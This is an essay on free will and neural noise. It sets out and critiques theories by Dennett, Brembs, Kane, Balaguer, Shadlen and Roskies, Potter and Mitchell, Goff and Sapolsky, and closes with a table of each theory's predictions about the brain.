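In a two-stage model, chance affects which options occur to someone, and the person then chooses among them for reasons. Suppose Tom finds a wallet and at first thinks only of keeping it or handing it to the police. Then some neurons fire by chance and remind him of a neighbour who once brought back his lost keys, and it occurs to him that he could take the wallet to its owner. He compares the three options and chooses this one because of his values, although noise led him to think of it.

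The American psychologist and philosopher William James proposed a model of this kind in 1884. Dennett, a compatibilist, worked out a version in 1978 to show libertarians how indeterminism could have a harmless place in a decision. In his version, considerations come to mind partly at random, and the person dismisses the irrelevant ones and reasons from the rest. The biologist Martin Heisenberg sees the beginnings of such a process in bacteria, which swim forward, tumble, and then swim off in a random direction. They tumble less often when conditions are improving, so they tend to reach food even though each new direction is random.

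Selection can make the result much more reliable than the ideas it starts from. Suppose that only one in ten of someone's ideas is good, but that they always recognise a good one. The chance that they have had at least one good idea is 65% after ten ideas and 96% after thirty.

In *Noise*, on his website Information Philosopher, Bob Doyle points out a timing problem. If each decision depended on a single quantum event, nothing would ensure that the event happened when and where it could produce a relevant idea. Doyle proposes that noise is always present throughout the brain, and that the brain lets it affect which ideas come up but suppresses it when evaluating them.

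The brain may be able to adjust how much noise affects its activity. Potter (2025) describes a possible mechanism in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*. When an animal's actions are not achieving its goals, cells in the brainstem release the chemical norepinephrine throughout the cortex. This makes it easier for noise to push networks out of their usual patterns of activity, so less obvious options can come up.

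The main objection to two-stage models is that they only move the luck to an earlier point. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Tom will think of returning the wallet, and that he will certainly return it if he thinks of it and keep it otherwise. If God replayed the scene many times, Tom would return the wallet about half the time, depending on whether the thought occurred to him. Frederick (2020), in *Free will and probability*, argues that putting chance before the act does not avoid the objection that the person doesn't control the act, and that chance has to come at the act of will itself.

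Supporters can reply that noise in the first stage never makes Tom act against his own judgement, whereas noise at the last moment might. This is an advantage, but it does not depend on indeterminism. If a pseudo-random number generator in Tom's head produced the ideas, he would have just as many to choose from and would evaluate them just as well. Dennett could accept this, but a libertarian could not, because only one outcome would then be possible.

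### Unpredictable animals

The neurobiologist Björn Brembs, who took part in the study of flies in a white cylinder, gives the two-stage model a biological basis. In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, Brembs (2010) argues that evolution selects against predictable behaviour. For example, a fish that senses a sudden pressure change on one side bends into a C and darts the other way. The tentacled snake exploits this by startling the fish with part of its body, so that the fish darts into the snake's mouth. Cockroaches are harder to trick because, although they turn away from a puff of air, the exact angle varies so much that a predator cannot tell where they will go.

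Animals can also change how variable their behaviour is. Tethered flies learned to stop turning left when experimenters shone a hot beam on them each time they tried. The sea snail *Aplysia* has variable feeding movements but can learn to make them regular. People become more consistent when they practise a golf swing, and both people and animals vary their behaviour more in unfamiliar situations. Brembs concludes that the brain produces much of the variability in behaviour and adjusts it to suit the circumstances, so this variability is not a defect.

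Brembs thinks that free will combines a random process with a lawful one, much as evolution combines chance mutations with natural selection, which keeps the useful ones. He thinks Hume was wrong to treat chance and necessity as the only possibilities. On this view, free will is a biological trait that animals have to different degrees, and it does not require consciousness. Randomness alone is not enough for responsibility, since nobody would blame a person for harm done in an epileptic seizure.

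The examples show that variability is useful, but not that it is undetermined. A cockroach needs to be unpredictable only to its predators, so a deterministic process too complicated for a toad to work out would protect it just as well. Brembs cites an experiment in which the same electrical stimulus to a leech's isolated nervous system sometimes produced the signals for swimming and sometimes those for crawling. The isolation rules out hidden stimuli from outside, but the state of the nervous system could have differed each time.

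Seymour Benzer's experiments with flies in the 1960s have a similar limitation. When Benzer put flies at one end of a tube and a light at the other, most of them ran towards the light. He then tested the runners and the others separately, and the same proportion ran in each group. So the flies that stayed behind were not a distinct type. Something that changes from minute to minute could still have determined what each fly did.

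Brembs rejects determinism because of quantum physics, but accepts that nobody knows how much quantum randomness contributes to behaviour. The biological argument does not depend on rejecting determinism. Compatibilists could accept the kind of free will it supports, because that free will consists in how flexibly an animal behaves.

### Trying to do two things at once

The American philosopher Robert Kane thinks free will requires more than flexibility. He accepts that people's characters determine many of their free actions, but thinks they are responsible for those actions only if some earlier, undetermined choices helped to form their characters. In his best-known example, a businesswoman is hurrying to a meeting when she sees an assault in an alley. She wants to help, but she also wants to get to the meeting for the sake of her career. Kane holds that she is trying to make both choices,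 although she can succeed in only one. The two efforts interfere with each other, and either could fail because of undetermined noise in her brain.

Information Philosopher quotes Kane as saying that indeterminism "plays only an interfering role, in the form of background noise". Very small uncertainties in the timing of spikes would be enough to produce this noise. On this view, people can be responsible for succeeding at something even if chance could have stopped them. In one of Kane's examples, a man slams his arm down on a glass table to break it, and undetermined events in his nerves affect how hard he hits it. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that it might not have broken, since he did what he was trying to do.

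This gives Kane a way to distinguish Tom from Ruth. Ruth was not trying to make her Geiger counter click. But if Tom was trying both to return the wallet and to keep it, either way he succeeds at something he was trying to do. It also gives Kane an answer to Strawson, because Tom's earlier character did not determine his choice, and the choice helps form his later character.

Critics find it odd to say that someone is trying to do two things they know are incompatible. A traveller who would be equally happy with either of two trains leaving at the same moment does not try to catch both. But the businesswoman feels a conflict that this traveller does not, so her case may be different.

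A more serious problem is that the man with the table had only one aim. Suppose he had wanted to spare the table as much as he wanted to break it, and noise in his arm weakened the blow. He would have got one of the things he wanted, but he would not have controlled which one. The same seems true of the businesswoman.

Kane accepts that she can't guarantee either outcome in advance. Potter quotes Kane's reply that such a choice is a kind of experiment with values. Her earlier reasons allow the choice without requiring it, and in making it she accepts responsibility for it. This is a good description of how people often commit themselves when unsure. However, someone can also accept responsibility for acting on a coin toss, so the reply does not explain how she controls which choice she makes.

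### Torn decisions as a scientific question

Balaguer's theory, which does not require two efforts, is about what he calls torn decisions, in which someone thinks that two or more options are about equally good and decides without resolving the conflict. He argues that such a decision is free if it is undetermined in the right way. The options must be roughly as likely at the moment of choice as the person's conscious reasons suggest, so that nothing hidden is pushing the person towards one of them. If Tom's reasons are evenly balanced and he really does have a 50% chance of returning the wallet, then nothing other than Tom picks the option, which Balaguer thinks is enough to make it Tom's own free choice.

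Pereboom would object that the absence of outside influences does not show that Tom has control, since perhaps nothing picks the option. Balaguer also says that it is an open scientific question whether torn decisions are undetermined in this way, and people can accept that whatever they think of the dispute about control.

Neuroscience could show that Balaguer's condition does not hold. If researchers could predict torn decisions 95% of the time from brain activity the person was unaware of, something hidden would be pushing people one way or the other. Soon and colleagues predicted button presses with 60% accuracy, which suggests a slight bias at most, and serious decisions may be different.

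Neuroscience seems much less able to give a positive answer. Even if every attempt at prediction failed and people in evenly balanced cases chose each option half the time, a fixed rule such as the doubling map could have produced the same record. The question is open, but a positive answer would require evidence from physics as well as recordings of brain activity.

### How careful to be

Shadlen and Roskies (2012) argue in *The Neurobiology of Decision-Making and Responsibility* that because the brain's evidence is noisy, everyone who makes decisions needs policies for dealing with uncertainty, such as how much accuracy to give up for speed. These policies differ between people and help explain why one person chooses better than another. Their argument does not rely on noise to provide alternative possibilities.

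They base this on experiments in which monkeys watch moving dots. Only some of the dots move in the same direction, and a monkey reports that direction by moving its eyes as soon as it is ready. Neurons in one visual area provide evidence about the motion from moment to moment. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area seem to add up this evidence. The neurons there that represent the monkey's choice reach about the same firing rate roughly 70 milliseconds before its eyes move, whether it decides quickly or slowly. Shadlen and Roskies interpret this rate as the threshold for a decision.

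The accumulation model shows why noise makes a policy necessary. Without noise, the total would always move towards the option the evidence favours, so a low threshold would be as accurate as a high one, and faster. With noise, a low threshold leads to more mistakes.

Two hunters each see a shape move in the bushes and have to judge whether it is a deer or a person. They receive equally good evidence, with a drift of 0.5 and a noise level of 1. The hasty hunter sets the bounds at 1 and −1, and the careful hunter sets them at 3 and −3. The hasty hunter is wrong 27% of the time. The careful hunter is wrong only 5% of the time, but takes nearly six times as long to decide. If the hasty hunter shoots a person, noise is part of the reason the total reached the wrong bound, but it doesn't excuse the hunter's willingness to shoot on so little evidence.

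This kind of blame depends on the risk someone takes, not on how the noise turns out. The hasty hunter was just as reckless when the shape really was a deer, and the careful hunter could still be unlucky.

The theory works just as well in a deterministic world, because the hunters would need a policy even if the noise came from a fixed rule. Shadlen and Roskies claim only that philosophers could use policies to connect a decision to the person who made it, not that policies are enough for responsibility. Strawson would ask whether the hunter chose to be hasty, and the experiments with monkeys and dots do not answer that question. But the theory does explain how a decision can reveal something about a person even when noise affects its outcome.

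### Organisms that use the slack in physics

Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell think that indeterminism is more important than this. Potter and colleagues had argued that physical states are slightly indefinite at every scale, so the laws of physics leave the future partly open. "Chance, Choice, and Control" (2025), a chapter of Potter's thesis written with Mitchell, discusses how anyone could control what they do in such a world.

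Potter and Mitchell argue that if the present state of the particles doesn't fix what happens next, there is some "causal slack", and the way a larger system is organised can help determine the outcome. They compare this to a computer, in which electrons obey the laws of physics but the hardware and the program restrict where they flow. Living things must constantly restrict what happens inside them to stay alive. Potter and Mitchell also point out that natural selection could not have favoured animals for controlling their behaviour if that control were random. So organisms must be able to control what they do even though their parts are noisy.

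Potter and Mitchell also reject the idea that a decision is like the spin of a roulette wheel in the head. In their view, someone torn between two holidays has to work out how much each reason matters to them, rather than starting with fixed weights, and the choice comes when activity across the brain settles into a stable state. This takes time, so a person who has come to favour Hawaii can't suddenly choose Colorado for no reason, but they can always go on thinking and change their mind. Potter and Mitchell consider this a better kind of freedom than being able to act against one's conclusions at the last moment.

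On this account, people control the details of what they do only as closely as they need to. When they don't care which option they take, or can't find out which is better, they can let noise break the tie. Potter and Mitchell think Libet's volunteers did this. The volunteers' real decision was to take part in the experiment, and they then let noise determine when they moved.

The philosopher Thomas Clark replied in *The Disutility of Indeterminism* (October 2025). He agrees that organisms have real power over what they do, but points out that on Potter and Mitchell's own account, organisms have this power because they restrict chance. If so, indeterminism can't make an action more up to the person, or the person more responsible for it. He also asks why anyone would want to be able to act differently from what their character, wishes and deliberation determine.

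Clark assumes that people control a choice only if they make it inevitable, which is too strict. A driver on an icy road may control a car well despite a small chance of skidding. But Clark's main point does not depend on this assumption. The driver does not have more control on ice than on a dry road, and Potter and Mitchell have to explain why a person would have more control in an indeterministic world than in a deterministic one.

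They would say that in a deterministic world, particles alone settle everything, leaving nothing for the brain's organisation to do. But a computer's program, their own example, restricts where electrons flow whether or not the electrons' movements are determined. If this restriction counts as control in an indeterministic world, it is hard to see why it would not count in a deterministic one.

### A million copies

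The British philosopher Philip Goff argues that quantum mechanics does not leave the slack that Mitchell is looking for. His example in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?* is whether he will water a plant called Susan. Suppose that the laws of quantum mechanics, applied to the state of his body and surroundings, give a 90% chance that he will. If someone made a million exact copies of him and his situation, about 900,000 would water the plant, and repeating the experiment would give about the same number every time. Goff thinks there would be no such regularity if the choice were really up to each copy. He concludes that fixed probabilities constrain people as much as deterministic laws do.

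This conclusion is too strong. Under determinism, all the copies would do the same thing, because each would have only one possible future. If each copy instead had a 90% chance of watering the plant, it could either water it or not. The total would typically vary by about 300 from one experiment to the next, and nothing would make any particular copy water the plant. Regular totals also do not show that people's choices are not up to them. A supermarket can forecast how much bread its customers will buy, and no one concludes from this that the customers are unable to choose.

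But the example is a problem for the idea of causal slack. Suppose the organisation of the brain contributes something that quantum mechanics leaves out, so that 950,000 copies water the plant instead of 900,000. The difference is more than 160 times the typical variation, so the probabilities from physics would be wrong. If the number stays at about 900,000, the extra contribution has not changed how often the copies water the plant.

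Potter and Mitchell could say that the physical state already includes the brain's organisation, since neurons and their connections are arrangements of particles. The probability would then be 90% partly because Goff is fond of the plant. This is a good reason to think the probability does not take away his control. But a compatibilist can say the same about a probability of 100%, so it is not a reason to think his control depends on indeterminism.

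In reply to van Inwagen's replay argument, Potter and Mitchell say that a decision has no definite probability before the person deliberates. There are too many possible situations for a brain to store the odds of every response to each, so it has to work out what to do at the time.

However, probabilities can exist without being stored anywhere. Imagine a chess program that evaluates its possible moves and uses a random number to choose among the best three. There are far too many positions for it to store a list of odds for each, so it has to work out its move each time. But the position and the program fix the probability of every move before it starts. If quantum mechanics applies to a brain and its surroundings, it fixes probabilities in the same way. Potter and Mitchell could avoid this conclusion by saying that some physical events have no definite probability, as in Aaronson's speculation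 about freebits, but that would go beyond standard quantum mechanics.

Goff suggests another way out for Mitchell. Perhaps the laws of physics describe only what happens when nothing else interferes, and a person's mind is one of the things that can interfere. A choice could then change the probabilities without breaking any law. This would give libertarians the room for free choice they need without relying on quantum randomness. It would work just as well if the laws of physics were deterministic, since a mind could interfere there too. Goff acknowledges that whether brains have such powers is a question for neurobiology.

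### Sapolsky and Mitchell

The American neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues in *Determined* (2023) that people have no free will, and that neither chaos nor quantum mechanics changes this. Chaotic systems are hard to predict, but they can still be deterministic. He doubts that quantum events affect behaviour, and thinks that if they did, they would make it random and not free.

In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) reports two of Sapolsky's reasons for doubting that quantum events matter. So many happen at once that they cancel out, and quantum effects are hard to sustain in a warm, wet brain. Sapolsky is right about chaos, but these two arguments are weak, because feedback in the brain can amplify chance events and decoherence does not make their outcomes certain.

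Mitchell therefore asks what could make behaviour determined. Sapolsky seems to accept that quantum events are undetermined and that neurons are noisy. For behaviour to be determined anyway, something at a higher level would have to force every decision to a single outcome. Sapolsky's evidence shows that genes, hormones, childhood and culture all influence what people do, but not that together they leave only one possibility.

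In Mitchell's view, Sapolsky imagines that each person has a fixed set of weights for their wishes and beliefs, and that a decision just applies those weights to the situation. Mitchell compares this to expecting a country's laws and past cases to produce the right sentence for every crime without a judge. New cases combine considerations in ways nobody foresaw, so a judge has to decide how much each consideration matters. People have to do the same in their own lives, with limited time and information, and often there is no single right answer.

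This is a good description of deliberation, but it does not show that deliberation is undetermined. A chess program without random numbers also has to evaluate positions that nobody foresaw, and it always makes the same move if it starts in the same state. Mitchell adds that thinking could be deterministic only if the underlying neurons were completely deterministic. That is strictly true, but a system with noisy parts can come extremely close to being deterministic, as a digital computer does.

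Much of the dispute is about responsibility. Sapolsky argues that people never chose what made them who they are, so they do not deserve blame or praise for what they do. Mitchell calls this argument circular because it assumes people had no free will at any earlier time. He points out that people can deliberately change their own characters, for example by learning self-control.

Sapolsky's argument is not quite circular, because he could reply with Strawson's Basic Argument, according to which someone who decides to become more patient must already have wanted to. Mitchell's point still matters because it shows that people help form their own characters. Whether that is enough for responsibility depends on whether responsibility has to be ultimate, and a study of neurons could not settle that.

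### What each theory predicts about the brain

| Theory | What the brain should be like | Does it require indeterminism? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage models | Noise affects which options come to mind more than how the person chooses among them | Only in libertarian versions |
| Brembs | Brains increase and reduce the variability of behaviour to suit the situation | No, although Brembs rejects determinism |
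| Kane | In some difficult choices, two efforts compete and noise can defeat either | Yes |
| Balaguer | In some torn decisions, nothing hidden makes one option much more likely | Yes |
| Shadlen and Roskies | Brains have adjustable policies for deciding on noisy evidence | No |
| Potter and Mitchell | Brains restrict noise closely when the outcome matters and less when it doesn't | Yes, according to them |
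| Goff's suggestion for Mitchell | Matter in the brain sometimes departs from what physics alone predicts | No |

Researchers could test two-stage models with a version of the double-pass method. They could ask people to list ways of spending a free afternoon and to choose from a printed list, then repeat both tasks some weeks later with the same printed list. If noise mainly affects which options come to mind, people's own lists should change more than their choices from the printed list. The two stages seem unlikely to be completely separate, because synapses in the cortex are unreliable in general, and in models of decision-making noise also affects the choice between fixed options.

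Potter and Mitchell cite a 2019 experiment by Uri Maoz and colleagues to support their view. The readiness potential, which appears before arbitrary movements, was absent when people made choices they cared about. This suggests that the brain makes the two kinds of choice differently. The experiment does not show that the choices people cared about involved less noise, because the readiness potential is not a direct measure of noise.

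The competition Kane describes resembles Rolls's model, in which two groups of cells suppress each other until one wins. But the same kind of competition could take place in a monkey judging which way dots are moving, so finding it in the businesswoman's brain would not show that she was making two efforts of will.

Kane's theory also makes her freedom depend on something that no recording of her neurons would reveal. If the noise in her brain came from a deterministic process with exactly the same statistics, her neurons would behave the same as far as anyone could tell. She would feel the same conflict and could make the same choice for the same reasons. But on Kane's theory, that choice could no longer be one of those that make her ultimately responsible for her character.
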